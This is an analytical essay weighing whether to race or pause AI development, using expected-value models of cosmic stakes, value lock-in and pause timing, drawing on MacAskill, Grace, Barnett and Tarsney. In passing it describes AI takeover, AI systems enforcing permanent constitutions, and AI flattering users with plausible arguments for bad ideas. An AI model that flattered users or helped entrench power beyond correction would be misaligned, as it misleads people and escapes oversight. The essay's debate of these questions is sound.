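A country could use space to make its lead permanent without attacking anyone. Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's energy, and nobody owns the rest. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this with Russia's expansion between the mid-1500s and 1900, when it used better military technology to increase its territory 50-fold. Russia has continued to benefit from that land long after losing its technological advantage.

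Whether space could also *create* a dominant power depends on how unequally countries would divide it. If a country with 60% of world output got 60% of the solar system, it would keep its advantage but not increase it. If it could take more than 90%, being ahead on Earth would matter much more. Forethought regards how unequal the division would be as a key uncertainty.

*3 stages of competition for the long term future* gives reasons to expect a very unequal division. Solar collectors in space could power asteroid mining, which would supply material for more collectors. The essay estimates that the first country to start would have about 80 times its initial collecting area after four years. A rival that noticed only then would need to invest $40 billion to match the first country's initial $500 million. Whoever built closest to the Sun could also shade everyone else's collectors.

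Forty billion dollars wouldn't deter a major government, since SpaceX was spending at about that annual rate in early 2026. Building and launching so many collectors in time might be harder. Several commenters doubted that such a gap would arise. One expected every country with the technology to start immediately. Another thought nobody could secretly develop an industry so far beyond what exists today, and a third suspected that growth on Earth would produce a winner before space mattered.

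Beyond the solar system, settlers may be able to keep whatever they reach. MacAskill and Moorhouse think star systems could be easier to defend than to attack, partly because a dust cloud would destroy a spacecraft arriving at near light speed. But slightly faster probes can overtake the first ones to leave. Sandberg found that when two groups race for the universe and each can see what the other is doing, the group with more resources shuts the other out completely. Building superintelligence first would therefore win the distant galaxies only if it also gave its builders the most resources.

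Racing could also leave fewer resources to win. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* warns that settlers in a free-for-all might use up resources to claim territory first. Governments could prevent some of this waste by agreeing how to divide space before anyone can take it, which would also make being first less important.

### A model of the race

Let x be the risk of catastrophe, w the chance that our side wins if there is no catastrophe, and r the value of a rival's future as a fraction of the value of ours. If a catastrophe leaves nothing worthwhile, the expected value of the future is

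(1 − x) × (w + (1 − w) × r) × V

where V is the value of the cosmic future if we win. Suppose that racing would raise our chance of winning from 50% to 70%, but would also raise the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 15%. These numbers are only for illustration. The table gives the expected value as a fraction of V:

| Value of a rival's future (r) | Without racing | With racing |
| --- | --- | --- |
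| 1 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| 0.8 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| 0.2 | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.60 |

Racing is better if r is below about 74%. The size of the universe cancels out again, so the answer depends on how bad it would be for the rival to win.

Cosmic stakes could justify spending a great deal of money to win, since money spent on Earth hardly affects V. But they can't justify a large extra risk of catastrophe in the same way, because a catastrophe would lose the galaxies we were trying to win. If we start with a 50% chance of winning and a 10% risk of catastrophe, raising the chance of winning by one percentage point justifies at most 0.2 points of extra risk when r is 0.8, and 1.2 points when r is 0.2.

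For two AI companies in the same country, r might be 0.95 or higher. Raising one company's chance of winning by 20 percentage points would then justify less than one percentage point of extra risk.

The model also assumes that being first decides everything. Suppose instead that a lead might not be decisive, in which case the two sides share the future equally. Racing is then worthwhile only if the chance that a lead is decisive exceeds 22% when r is 0.2, or 44% when r is 0.5.

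Racing looks a little better if a future under a misaligned AI would have some value. With Christiano's guess of 25%, the two policies are almost exactly equal when r is 0.8.

So far the rival has not reacted. Suppose it can race too, and that each side's racing adds five points of risk and shifts the odds by 20 points in its own favour. From our point of view, the expected values are:

| Who races? | r = 0.8 | r = 0.2 |
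| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 0.81 | 0.54 |
| Only us | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Only the rival | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Both | 0.72 | 0.48 |

When r is 0.2, we do better by racing, whether or not the rival races. If the rival has the same opinion of us, both sides race and each ends up with 0.48, though each would have had 0.54 if neither had raced. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and both would gain from an enforceable agreement not to race. When r is 0.8, we do slightly better by not racing, even if the rival races.

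### Grace's Trojan horse

AI companies could therefore be racing even though it isn't in their interest. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, compares this to champions playing chess at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. They really are playing chess, but they have misunderstood how to win. She thinks the mistake matters because people use the race to justify imposing large risks on others and to dismiss agreements, assuming that rivals won't stop because they have too much to gain from racing.

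In her main image, several cities hurry to pull wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do. Nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers. If they contain soldiers, a city gains nothing by having the biggest horse in its square. She uses the image to challenge the assumption that whoever builds superintelligence first will control it.

In *Winning the power to lose* (2025), Grace made a similar point about the struggle over AI policy. When she was about twelve, her little brother kept taking off his seatbelt in the car and she kept putting it back on. She happened to be winning when a van hit them. Because her brother had lost the struggle, he stayed in his seat and grew up healthy. She argues that when people share an outcome, they should all want whoever is right about the danger to get their way.

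Several readers doubted that the outcome of AI is shared to that extent. One thought some accelerationists might try to "run away with the whole game". Another, Knight Lee, pointed out some people take the risk seriously and race anyway, because they think things will go better if their own country builds superintelligence. He considered this mostly a disagreement about how dystopian a rival's future would be.

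In the model, that disagreement is about r. Grace is right that accelerationists and their critics share an interest in judging the risk of catastrophe correctly, because everyone benefits from lowering it. But if r is low, they can agree about the risk and still have opposing interests in who wins.

### The case for racing anyway

The best reply to Grace is that someone will build superintelligence whatever we do, so it is better for the most careful developer to build it first. Suppose our superintelligence carries a 10% risk of catastrophe and the rival's carries 30%, and racing adds five percentage points to each. With r at 0.8 and the same chances of winning as before, racing raises expected value from 0.73 to 0.75, whereas it lowered expected value when both sides were equally careful.

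This reply works only for a developer that really is more careful, and every competitor can claim to be. Competition also tends to make developers less careful. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that the countries most willing to cut corners on safety could get ahead, and that more conscientious ones might lower their standards to keep up.

A leader could also use its lead to make AI safer. A company would need a two-year lead to take the two-year pause that Greenblatt recommends without falling behind. This is a good reason to protect a lead, for instance by guarding secrets or restricting chip exports. It is a weaker reason to build AI faster, because that may make rivals hurry too. A leader who believes that the first superintelligence will determine who gets the universe will also be reluctant to stop just before building it.

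Other defenders of racing think r is very low or even negative. One commenter on Grace's essay said that many Ukrainians would prefer extinction to having Russia shape their descendants' values. If r were −0.5, racing would roughly double the expected value of the future, from 0.23 to 0.47. A tyranny might deserve such a low value if it could last as long as the galaxies, but we can't infer from a government's crimes today how its successors would treat people a million years from now.

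Rivals also tend to think badly of each other. If each side believes the other's future would be worth only a fifth as much as its own, at least one of them is wrong by any impartial standard.

Authoritarian states might also overtake democracies that slow down. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that such states could expand their industry faster by reinvesting more of their output or ignoring environmental rules. This supports the worry about falling behind, but it also means a democracy could build superintelligence first and still lose the lead.

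Even a country that cares only about its own share may do better by making a deal. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that a smaller share of a much larger total could be worth more than a country should expect to get by competing. Suppose a rival's galaxies are worth nothing to us, and value grows with the square root of the resources we control. Half the resources would then be worth 71% as much to us as all of them. With a 10% risk of catastrophe, an equal split has an expected value of 0.64, compared with 0.60 for racing.

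If value instead grows in proportion to resources, the equal split is worth 0.45 and racing is better. A total utilitarian who thinks the rival would waste its half therefore has more reason to race than a government with more ordinary ambitions. Most governments would probably be content with ten billion galaxies if they could check that the other side was keeping to its half.

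## Could haste fix bad values across the cosmic future?

An AI that obeys its makers will carry out bad instructions as well as good ones. People in a hurry could use it to settle billions of galaxies and fill them with something only slightly worthwhile, without killing anyone or losing control of the AI. If nobody could reverse the decision later, the loss would be astronomical, and far larger than the waste from a few years' delay.

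The philosopher William MacAskill gives a detailed version of this argument in *Better Futures*, a series of essays that Forethought published in 2025. He wrote two of the essays with Fin Moorhouse. The series argues that the best futures are a narrow target, that AI could make early decisions last almost indefinitely, and that people may have to make those decisions very quickly.

### How far could a surviving future fall short?

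MacAskill thinks humanity has a better than 80% chance of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century. But he expects the futures in which it survives to achieve, on average, less than 10% of the best feasible value. If we take 80% and 10% as round numbers, the expected value of the future is

0.8 × 0.1 = 8% of the best feasible value

Removing every risk to survival would raise this to 10%, a gain of two percentage points, while making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points. Nobody knows how to do either, but even a small improvement in the average quality of surviving futures, from 10% to 12.5%, would be worth as much as eliminating the whole risk of catastrophe.

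The 10% is a rough judgement that could easily change again. In his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill put the figure below 1%. The arguments in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) raised his estimate to around 10%. After a closer look, he revised it to between 5% and 10%, which is still at least five times his 2022 figure.

The percentages measure a future's value against the best feasible future, defined as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A future scores 10% if having it for certain is exactly as good as a 10% chance of the best feasible future and a 90% chance of extinction. So anyone who gives a free, happy and peaceful civilisation a score of 10% must think that an 11% chance of the best feasible future, with extinction otherwise, would be better. Most people would find that hard to believe, and MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that their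 view isn't intuitively obvious.

They defend it with an example they call common-sense utopia. A hundred billion people are alive at any time, all of them happy, free and at peace, and animals hardly suffer. On the impersonal view, with value adding up across lives, this future achieves only a tiny fraction of the value possible. Even Bostrom's lower estimate for the Virgo Supercluster allows for 10^23 people, a trillion times as many. Other flaws could lose just as much value. The society might own digital minds as property and give them much worse lives than it could. It might fill space with blissful minds that lack knowledge and friendship, when those matter too, or spend its resources on friendship and art when only bliss matters. The inhabitants might be content and never notice the mistake.

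Forethought illustrates this with a simple model in which the value of the future is the product of five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The average factor is ½, but the average product is only

(½)^5 ≈ 3%

and just one future in a thousand scores above about 48%. A future that is perfect on four factors and scores 0.1 on the fifth is worth 0.1 overall. The result depends on multiplying. If the factors were equally important and we averaged them instead, the same future would score 0.82.

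Someone who thinks value levels off quickly could therefore regard common-sense utopia as nearly as good as possible. They would still have reason to prevent tyranny or mass suffering, but much less reason to delay AI in search of something better.

### How could one generation's decision last for billions of years?

MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that advanced AI could make lock-in possible, where someone fixes values, institutions or rulers so firmly that they persist for a very long time. People who doubt that we can improve the distant future often object that our influence will fade, since dynasties fall, religions split, and children disagree with their parents. MacAskill replies that past rulers lacked the technology to stop change. They died, they couldn't choose the next generation's values, and they couldn't build institutions that would reliably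 follow their wishes. Advanced AI could remove all these limits.

One of MacAskill's mechanisms is an institution that AI enforces. A government could train an AI to understand a constitution and aim to enforce it, then put that AI in charge of the police and the army. The government would store copies of the AI in many places so that no single disaster could destroy it. The AIs doing the work would keep learning and might drift from their original goals, so the government would occasionally reload the first version to check them. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to settle what the US Constitution means. Two countries could make a treaty permanent in a similar way if each could verify that the other's military AIs were loyal to the treaty.

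Rulers themselves might also last. MacAskill suggests that if Stalin had been able to copy his mind into a computer, he could have lived indefinitely and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. A future dictator might be able to design citizens who sincerely love the regime, and then wouldn't need secret police.

Values could also be locked in without a dictator. Ordinary parents and companies could design children and AIs to share the moral beliefs of the day, which would end the moral change that comes when one generation replaces another. People might also alter their own minds. A religious zealot, for example, could make himself permanently unable to doubt.

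The division of space could have equally lasting effects if settlers can defend what they first receive. A first-come rule would favour whoever had the best rockets at the time, and an auction would favour the richest. Equal shares for everyone alive would leave out later generations and perhaps digital minds.

A regime wouldn't need to have all this technology from the start. MacAskill describes a "lock-in escape velocity", at which a government that is secure for ten years uses them to secure the next twenty, then the next forty, and so on. Suppose it has a 90% chance of surviving each stage. Twenty-seven stages add up to more than a billion years, so its chance of lasting that long is

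0.9^27 ≈ 6%

An ordinary regime with a 10% chance of collapsing each decade has about one chance in 38,000 of lasting a thousand years. Almost all of the difference comes from assuming that each stage is no riskier than the last, even though it is twice as long.

One reader of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* questioned that assumption, objecting that several immortal rulers or AI institutions with conflicting values would go on competing, so natural selection would continue to shape the future. MacAskill answers that a single power might dominate, or that defence might become so easy that nobody could conquer anyone else. He acknowledges that new weapons eventually overcame every past advantage for defenders, such as castles and trenches. He thinks this pattern could end once civilisation has invented nearly everything it can, but nobody knows whether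 or when that will happen.

Overall, he expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century, mostly because of events other than human extinction or an AI takeover. That would leave about two thirds for later centuries.

As Forethought points out, anyone who opposes AI takeover for the sake of the distant future already accepts part of this argument. If the values of an AI that seized control could matter for billions of years, so could the values of the people who control an obedient AI.

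### Why would speed make bad lock-in more likely?

MacAskill's main worry is an intelligence explosion, a period of very fast progress that could begin once AI does most AI research. In 2025, well before the shorter forecasts made in late 2026, he put the chance of one starting within ten years at over one in three. Inventions that might otherwise take centuries could then arrive within years or decades, and leaders would face many decisions with lasting effects at nearly the same time.

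Faster progress also affects who makes those decisions. A lead of a few months gives more power when AI improves quickly, so one country or company is more likely to dominate. Governments that suddenly face new biological weapons may have good reasons to introduce mass surveillance, which can then keep them in power. MacAskill expects space settlement to begin only a few years after leaders realise it is near. He thinks that, by default, whoever seizes resources in space would keep them ("seizers keepers").

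Some influences for the better may be too slow. For instance, people who care about distant generations tend to save more, so they could gradually gain control of a larger share of the world's wealth. But if a few governments divided up the galaxies first, those people would have little influence over the division.

In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill therefore argues for slowing the intelligence explosion, because this would postpone many of the decisions at once. We can work out how much better the future would have to become to justify the delay. Let g be the proportional improvement in the average surviving future. The improvement and the losses from waiting both apply to surviving futures, so the earlier exchange-rate condition becomes simply

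g > (b + c) × T

where b is the background risk, c is the cosmic delay cost and T is the length of the delay in years. If a delay raises the average surviving future from 10% to 10.1% of the best feasible value, g is 1%. With c at 10^-10 and no background risk, that makes up for the resources lost in about 100 million years. At a background risk of 0.01% a year, it justifies a delay of about a century.

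The same tenth of a percentage point is worth more if futures are worse to begin with:

| Average surviving future without a delay | Gain from adding 0.1 points | Delay justified at b = 0.01% | Delay justified at b = 0.1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 10% | 950 years | 95 years |
| 5% | 2% | 200 years | 20 years |
| 10% | 1% | 100 years | 10 years |
| 50% | 0.2% | 20 years | 2 years |

But if good futures are so rare that the average is 1%, a delay may also be less likely to add a tenth of a percentage point, so a pessimist can't use the top row as it stands.

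A two-year pause would have to raise the average only from 10% to 10.02% to offset a background risk of 0.1% a year, even if it did nothing to reduce the risk of AI takeover. But nobody has evidence precise enough to detect a change that small, or even to show that the pause would raise the average at all.

### Could governments slow an intelligence explosion?

MacAskill sees two main obstacles. If AI progress is very fast, a country that breaks an agreement might overtake its rival before the rival finds out. And much of the progress could come from better software, which is harder to regulate than factories.

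He is more hopeful about what leaders want. An economy that doubles every six months would be destabilising for those in power, who have little reason to gamble on a new order. He also expects spies to discover most cheating. Other countries could then speed up too, which would make cheating less tempting.

Some of his proposals wouldn't need a treaty. A country with a large lead could use part of it to go more slowly. It could require human approval at important stages of AI research, or decline to pool its companies' computing power, since pooling might roughly triple the computing power available for the largest training runs. Limits on the physical economy would be easier to check, because other countries can see chip factories and power stations. An agreement to leave the Sun's unclaimed energy alone would lower the ceiling on industrial growth about a billionfold.

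Paul Christiano suggested a different way to gain time for deliberation, by separating it from competition. He imagined people quickly reaching agreements to protect groups that deliberate slowly from a large competitive loss. Many people could then spend years or decades deciding what to do with their share while still living on Earth as biological humans. He called this his single best guess but didn't think it especially likely.

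If separate deliberation worked, AI could advance quickly while moral decisions remained slow, so there would be less need for a pause. But the groups would have to reach agreements before anyone gained a decisive lead, and faster AI would leave them less time to do so. They would also need to agree on limits, because separate deliberation works less well when a group wants to harm others, for example by torturing its enemies.

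MacAskill's goal, which he calls viatopia, is a society that can guide itself towards a very good future without having chosen one in advance. In a February 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin, he compared it to the US Constitutional Convention, which set up a process for making decisions instead of settling every question. He also argued for spreading power widely, because he thinks any single ruler probably has mistaken values and is less likely to correct them when nobody argues back.

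### Should a pause come now or later?

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography and digital currencies, thinks that MacAskill's pessimism about the future supports pausing AI immediately. MacAskill prefers a pause after AI reaches human level. Dai argues that the early stages of AI development offer many chances to improve the future, and that we lose them if we pass through those stages unprepared.

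Dai is particularly concerned about philosophy. AI learns best from large amounts of data and from tasks with quick, easy-to-get feedback, such as coding and mathematics. Questions about what makes a future good have neither. AI might therefore become very good at inventing technology and persuading people while remaining a poor judge of how to use that technology. It could even slow philosophical progress by producing plausible arguments for bad ideas and flattering users about their own ideas. Dai regards this as another reason to pause or stop AI, besides the usual worries about losing control of it.

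During a pause, MacAskill would want people to work on metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and how it makes progress. He would also use the time to interest AI companies in building systems that are uncertain about morality and try to find out what is right, and to make such systems safer. He doubts that companies will build these systems by default, because he expects them to prefer models that make predictable moral judgements and avoid controversy.

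Tom Davidson, who works with MacAskill at Forethought, would rather have an international pause in two years than one today. He tentatively estimates that a pause could be ten times as useful once AI can help with these problems. AI may be well suited to helping with philosophy, which needs only thinking, whereas much of science has to wait for experiments. Davidson thinks pausing shortly after GPT-4's release would have achieved almost nothing, and he fears that a pause with no visible results would make people less willing to try again.

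Dai answered that there could be more than one pause. An early pause could build the means of enforcement, set a precedent, and produce AI that is more useful during the next one.

Their disagreement depends largely on how an early pause would affect the chance of a later one. Suppose, as Davidson suggests, that a later pause is worth ten times as much as an early one. An early pause is then worthwhile unless it lowers the chance of the later one by more than ten percentage points. If it raises that chance by ten points, as Dai might hope, its total value doubles. Neither offers evidence about whether an early pause is more likely to raise or lower that chance. There are few precedents, because past research pauses didn't come in planned sequences.

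They also disagree about how good AI is at philosophy. Davidson thinks recent systems have been fairly good at it, but agreed that AI that can't do philosophy properly won't speed it up at all. Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* gives further grounds for optimism, arguing that AI could plausibly imitate whatever allows humans to make philosophical progress, and that superintelligent AI might find ways to train better philosophers. This argument is harder to trust because people disagree about how to recognise good philosophy. A moral argument can be persuasive and still be wrong, and nobody can check it the way a programmer checks code by running it.

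### Could a pause lock in bad values too?

If leaders support a pause because it protects their position, they may want to keep it after it has stopped being useful. They would also control the organisation that enforced it, including its inspectors, surveillance and computing power. MacAskill accepts that plans to slow AI through a single country or project carry a strong risk of creating one extremely powerful body. He prefers arrangements that divide power among several companies or democracies.

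A pause on advanced AI would at least deny those leaders the strongest tools for lock-in. Dictators would still age, citizens would still raise children who disagree with them, and nobody would have an AI army to enforce a constitution forever. A pause would therefore be most dangerous if it put the wrong people in charge when AI development resumed, or if it exempted their own AI projects.

A small chance of this could outweigh the benefits of a pause. Suppose a pause has a 1% chance of entrenching a regime that halves the value of the average surviving future. The average then falls from 10% to 9.95%, and the pause would have to add 0.05 percentage points in other ways to make up for it. That is more than twice what a two-year pause needs to offset a background risk of 0.1% a year.

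War is another danger because, even if civilisation survived, a large war might destroy existing democracies and leave people less trusting and less open-minded. MacAskill suspects that the world is more democratic today than it would be in most reruns of history. If he is right, the chance of extinction understates how much could be lost by waiting.

More time also doesn't guarantee wiser decisions. Factory farming didn't exist in 1900, yet by 2025 it killed over 70 billion land animals a year. Researchers have known for decades about better voting systems than most democracies use, but hardly any major institution has adopted them. Reflection could even make people's moral views diverge. Forethought compares these views to walkers who set out from the same place in different directions and get farther apart the longer they walk.

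Superintelligent advice could help people correct factual mistakes and bad reasoning, and MacAskill thinks society is more likely to use too little of it than too much. But politicians usually choose advisers who share their outlook, and they might choose AI advisers the same way. This possibility weakens both the case for haste and the case for delay, because neither faster AI nor extra years will help people who don't want to change their minds.

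Disagreement doesn't have to ruin the future if people can make deals. In one of Forethought's examples, people with ordinary values turn the Milky Way into a common-sense utopia while total utilitarians take the other galaxies, so each side gets nearly everything it wants. This would be much harder to arrange after one side had claimed the galaxies.

For that reason, people may need to make some agreements before they know much. While countries don't know which will lead in space, each has a reason to accept a fair division, because it might otherwise end up with nothing. A country that is already far ahead has much less reason to share. The Outer Space Treaty, which forbids countries to claim the Moon or other celestial bodies, dates from 1967, two years before anyone walked on the Moon. But in the *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse says he doesn't expect binding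 treaties about space to hold, although he thinks some useful policies wouldn't depend on them.

Early agreements are also more likely to contain mistakes, so MacAskill wants new laws and institutions to expire unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson proposed a limit of 19 years for every law and constitution. Intelsat, an international project that built the first global network of communications satellites, began with temporary agreements. Negotiations for permanent agreements started five years later, and those agreements took effect after another four. Other countries were more willing to join the United States because the first terms weren't final.

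However, a spacecraft that has already left for another galaxy can't be recalled when an expiry date passes. MacAskill suggests including a clause in new space laws that would allow travel beyond the solar system only with international agreement. He thinks the clause might pass without much opposition now, while hardly anyone expects to make the journey.

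## Can astronomical stakes settle the dispute when both sides invoke them?

Someone who wants to speed up AI might argue that 3 × 10^46 people could live in a civilisation that filled the Virgo Supercluster for ten billion years. On this view, a one-year pause would lose 3 × 10^36 of those lives, about 4 × 10^26 times the number of people alive today. They might conclude that governments should refuse to pause, because no accident on Earth could do harm on that scale.

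Someone who wants to slow AI down can start from the same figure. A catastrophe would lose all 3 × 10^46 lives. If a one-year pause lowered the chance of catastrophe by one in a billion, it would save 3 × 10^37 lives in expectation. They could then argue that no medicine or economic boom could do that much good, so governments should pause at once.

The figure of 3 × 10^46 can't settle the dispute, because it multiplies both the loss from delay and the loss from catastrophe. It cancels as before, leaving only c, the fraction of cosmic value lost to delay, to compare with d, the reduction in risk. Bostrom's larger estimate of 10^58 lives would make both arguments sound more impressive without changing the answer.

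The accelerationist in this example ignored the risk of catastrophe, and the safety advocate assumed that a pause would reduce it. If a pause instead raised the risk by one in a billion, perhaps by moving research to a less careful country, the safety advocate's arithmetic would favor speed. The two sides therefore disagree about d, the amount by which a pause would change the risk, and they can't work that out from the number of stars. Guillaume Verdon has put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at "zero or near zero", according to Truthdig. If he is right, a pause could remove almost no risk, however large the future might be.

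### Counting the future on one side only

The large number affects the answer if it multiplies only one side. In June 2026 Rob Wiblin, host of the *80,000 Hours Podcast*, objected to counting benefits over millions of years but not downsides.

Suppose a year's pause would lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point. If we count the future lives lost to the delay but count extinction only as the deaths of eight billion people, the pause loses 3 × 10^36 lives and saves 80 million. If we also count the future lives that extinction would prevent, the pause saves 3 × 10^44, a hundred million times as many as it loses.

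Matthew Barnett, who replied to Wiblin, had already made a more radical proposal in January, to leave the cosmic future out on both sides. Counting it on both sides is consistent, but it makes present people almost irrelevant. With 3 × 10^46 lives at stake, lowering the risk by 2 × 10^-39 would be worth as much as preventing all 62 million deaths that occur in a year.

### Barnett's argument from unpredictability

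Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, points out that people rarely use billion-year arguments about anything else. Hardly anyone would support a catastrophic war because somebody calculated it would bring enormous benefits over the next billion years. Even in housing policy, where researchers have plenty of data, experts disagree about what a new rule will do over twenty or thirty years. He thinks claims about the effects of AI policy over billions of years aren't credible, and that we should judge it by effects we can predict, such as faster medical progress and higher incomes.

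Barnett would still accept a one-year pause that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year pause that cut it by one. Both answers fit the person-affecting calculation, in which each year of delay must cut the risk by about 0.75 percentage points to be worthwhile.

He also says supporters of delay would have to show that it puts the world on a permanently better path and that later events won't erase its effects. He considers this an extraordinarily strong claim.

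Good evidence supports some of this pessimism. The philosopher Christian Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023), notes that political and economic experts often predict little better than chance, and that forecasts get worse as they reach further ahead. He knows of no collection of forecasts over more than a century that would let anyone measure their accuracy.

Some distant effects are easy to predict. Tarsney gives the example of burying a corrosion-resistant object deep underground, where we can be fairly confident it will remain in a million years, although its survival won't matter to anyone. American regulators set million-year radiation limits for the proposed nuclear waste site at Yucca Mountain because radioactive decay is much better understood than politics. In a comment on Barnett's post, Charlie Guthmann imagined an observer five million years ago who knew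 that humans would evolve. The observer couldn't have predicted much about human history, but might have guessed that humans would come to dominate and that chimpanzees would decline.

Extinction has a predictable long-term effect because it is permanent. Ammonites, for example, died out 66 million years ago and haven't returned. If AI killed everyone, we could be confident that there would be no humans in the year 5000 without knowing anything else about that year. It is difficult to predict whether a pause would prevent the extinction. That forecast covers the next decade or two, the same period over which Barnett predicts AI's medical benefits.

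### How quickly do long-run effects fade?

Tarsney modelled how much the fading of our influence matters, comparing two ways to spend $1 million. Public health programmes in poor countries would add about 10,000 years of healthy life. Work on existential risk would make civilisation slightly more likely to survive the next thousand years, and any benefit would come after that.

He makes the deliberately pessimistic assumption that if all of humanity worked on nothing but the second option for a thousand years, the chance of survival would rise by one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labour, so it would raise the chance by p = 2 × 10^-14.

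The benefit lasts until what Tarsney calls a nullifying event, after which it no longer matters whether civilisation survived the first thousand years. A later catastrophe could destroy the civilisation that the money saved. Or, if humanity had died out, another intelligent species might have evolved or arrived from elsewhere to take its place. If such events happen at a constant rate r, the chance that none has happened after t years is e^(−rt). The expected benefit is then

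p × ∫ v(t) × e^(−rt) dt

where v(t) is the yearly value of having a civilisation at time t. If people settle space at a tenth of the speed of light, v grows roughly with the cube of time. For any r above zero, though, the exponential term eventually shrinks faster than v grows, so the most distant future adds very little.

With 300 million people around each star, the work on existential risk does more good than the health programmes if r is below about one in 7,400 a year. If humanity stays on Earth, r has to be below about one in 80 million a year, a very demanding threshold that depends heavily on the pessimistic p. If $1 million reduced risk by one in ten billion, and the solar system eventually supported a hundred times as much value as today, r could be as high as 0.6% a year.

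Tarsney concludes that the far future can still matter more than the near future, but perhaps on a scale of thousands or millions of years rather than billions. With one nullifying event every 100,000 years, for example, 99% of the expected benefit comes within about a million years.

We can apply the same idea to the trade that Barnett rejects, a ten-year delay for one percentage point of extinction risk. Assume that the population stays at 8.2 billion and that a year of life counts equally whoever lives it. Let D be the average number of years for which survival would continue to make a difference, and L the number of years lost by each person who dies because of the delay. The delay is worth it if

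0.01 × 8.2 billion × D > 10 × 62 million × L

or roughly D > 7.6 × L. If each person loses 30 years, the difference has to last about 230 years on average. If AI would have let them live for 1,400 years, as in Bostrom's simplest model, it has to last about 10,600. This calculation favours Barnett's side, because it ignores everyone born in place of those who die.

A supporter of delay therefore doesn't have to predict anything over billions of years or show that the effect is permanent. Ten thousand years is a long time, but it is under 5% of the time humanity would have left if it lasted as long as a typical mammal species, which *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021) puts at over 200,000 years.

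It is less clear whether humanity would last that long. At a background risk of 0.1% a year, D is about a thousand years, which is enough if each person who dies loses 30 years of life but not if they lose 1,400. Barnett also expects humans to lose control to AI eventually, even if they avoid it now. If that had a 1% chance of happening each year and ended the benefit, D would be at most about 100 years, and he would be right to reject the trade in both cases. His objection is strongest as a claim that the danger from AI will remain high after a delay. Supporters of a pause hope to use the time to lower that danger, so the objection's strength again depends on how much they could lower it.

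Tarsney thinks that improvements in institutions or social values are generally less persistent than survival. Later generations can undo a reform, or might have made it anyway a few decades later. This weakens the argument that a pause would improve the future by giving people time to choose better values. William MacAskill answers that advanced AI could make it possible to lock in values or institutions. He may be right, but nobody has yet used AI to do this, so we have better evidence that extinction lasts than that lock-in would.

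### Does unpredictability also remove the cosmic case for speed?

If nobody can predict the effects of AI policy over billions of years, nobody can know that a pause would lose galaxies. To claim even the tiny benefit c, an accelerationist has to believe that a one-year head start would last until the last reachable stars burn out. But rivals might catch up, governments might delay the launch of probes, or a war might set everyone back. Tarsney leaves attempts to bring space settlement forward outside his model because they don't move the world from one lasting state into another, so his defence of long-term thinking doesn't directly support acceleration.

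We also don't know whether faster progress would make humanity end sooner, which would cancel the benefit of an earlier start. Toby Ord concludes in the abstract of his Forethought paper that this uncertainty undermines the case for advancing progress.

Anyone who calls the far future completely unpredictable also can't claim to know whether future lives will be worth living. The number of those lives cancels when we compare delay with catastrophe, but the comparison still depends on whether their value is positive or negative. Guthmann observed that we don't know whether expansion into space would create more happiness than suffering. If it would create more suffering, both cosmic arguments reverse. If we have no idea either way, the expected value of the cosmic future might be close to zero, in which case it would support neither side.

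Barnett can accept all this because his case for speed rests on people alive today. Effective accelerationists want AI to spread consciousness through the galaxy, so they can't accept it. If they use Barnett's argument to dismiss the risk of losing the cosmic future, they also have to give up the argument that a pause wastes the energy of burning stars.

Barnett's near-term case also requires forecasts. Guthmann objected that Barnett can't "claim cluelessness on the harms" and then treat the benefits as guaranteed. Guthmann estimated that new drugs would take at least seven years to win approval even if AI invented them instantly. If sufficiently capable AI arrived in 2030, patients would see little effect before the early 2040s. He also pointed out that many people die from smoking, drinking and obesity, although everyone knows these are harmful.

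Barnett says better medical AI alone wouldn't be enough to reverse ageing or cure cancer. More spending on medical research in 1925 wouldn't have produced MRI scanners, because they needed industries that didn't exist yet, such as large-scale production of liquid helium. He expects general-purpose AI agents to build up the whole economy that medicine depends on. This theory is reasonable, but it makes his prediction harder to get right, because the prediction now covers most of the economy as well as medicine.

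Another commenter, Vasco Grilo, agrees with Barnett about the far future but thinks predictability depends on how much the world changes rather than how many years pass. If the economy grew ten times as fast, he would expect the period we can predict to shrink from a few decades to a few years. The benefits Barnett predicts would arrive during that kind of growth. We should probably still expect AI to save many lives, but with much less confidence than we would usually have in a near-term forecast.

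### Does the AI dispute depend on tiny probabilities?

Many people distrust expected value when it combines a tiny probability with a vast reward. A one in 10^30 chance of securing 3 × 10^46 lives is worth 3 × 10^16 lives in expectation, almost four million times the present population. Someone who followed this arithmetic would let everyone on Earth die for a gamble that will almost certainly fail. Philosophers call this willingness fanaticism, and they disagree about how to avoid it without creating other problems.

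Tarsney worries that his own conclusion depends on tiny probabilities. If we give space settlement a one-in-a-thousand chance, and then give a one-in-a-thousand chance to a civilisation stable enough that r is at most one in a million a year, spending $1 million on existential risk still does about 47 times as much expected good as spending it on the health programmes. But nearly all of that good depends on an outcome with a probability of about 2 × 10^-20. He suggests testing a choice by ignoring its most extreme outcomes, both best and worst, and seeing how much probability we have to remove before the other option wins. If removing a tiny amount is enough, the choice depends on very unlikely outcomes.

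A government deciding whether to pause AI usually faces probabilities much larger than one in a million. Ryan Greenblatt thinks a two-year pause could reduce the risk of takeover by ten percentage points or more. Barnett has put the chance that all intelligent life dies out this century at around 1%, and he recognises that not everyone would call this very low. People buy insurance against less likely events, and even someone who ignored every probability below one in a million would have to consider these.

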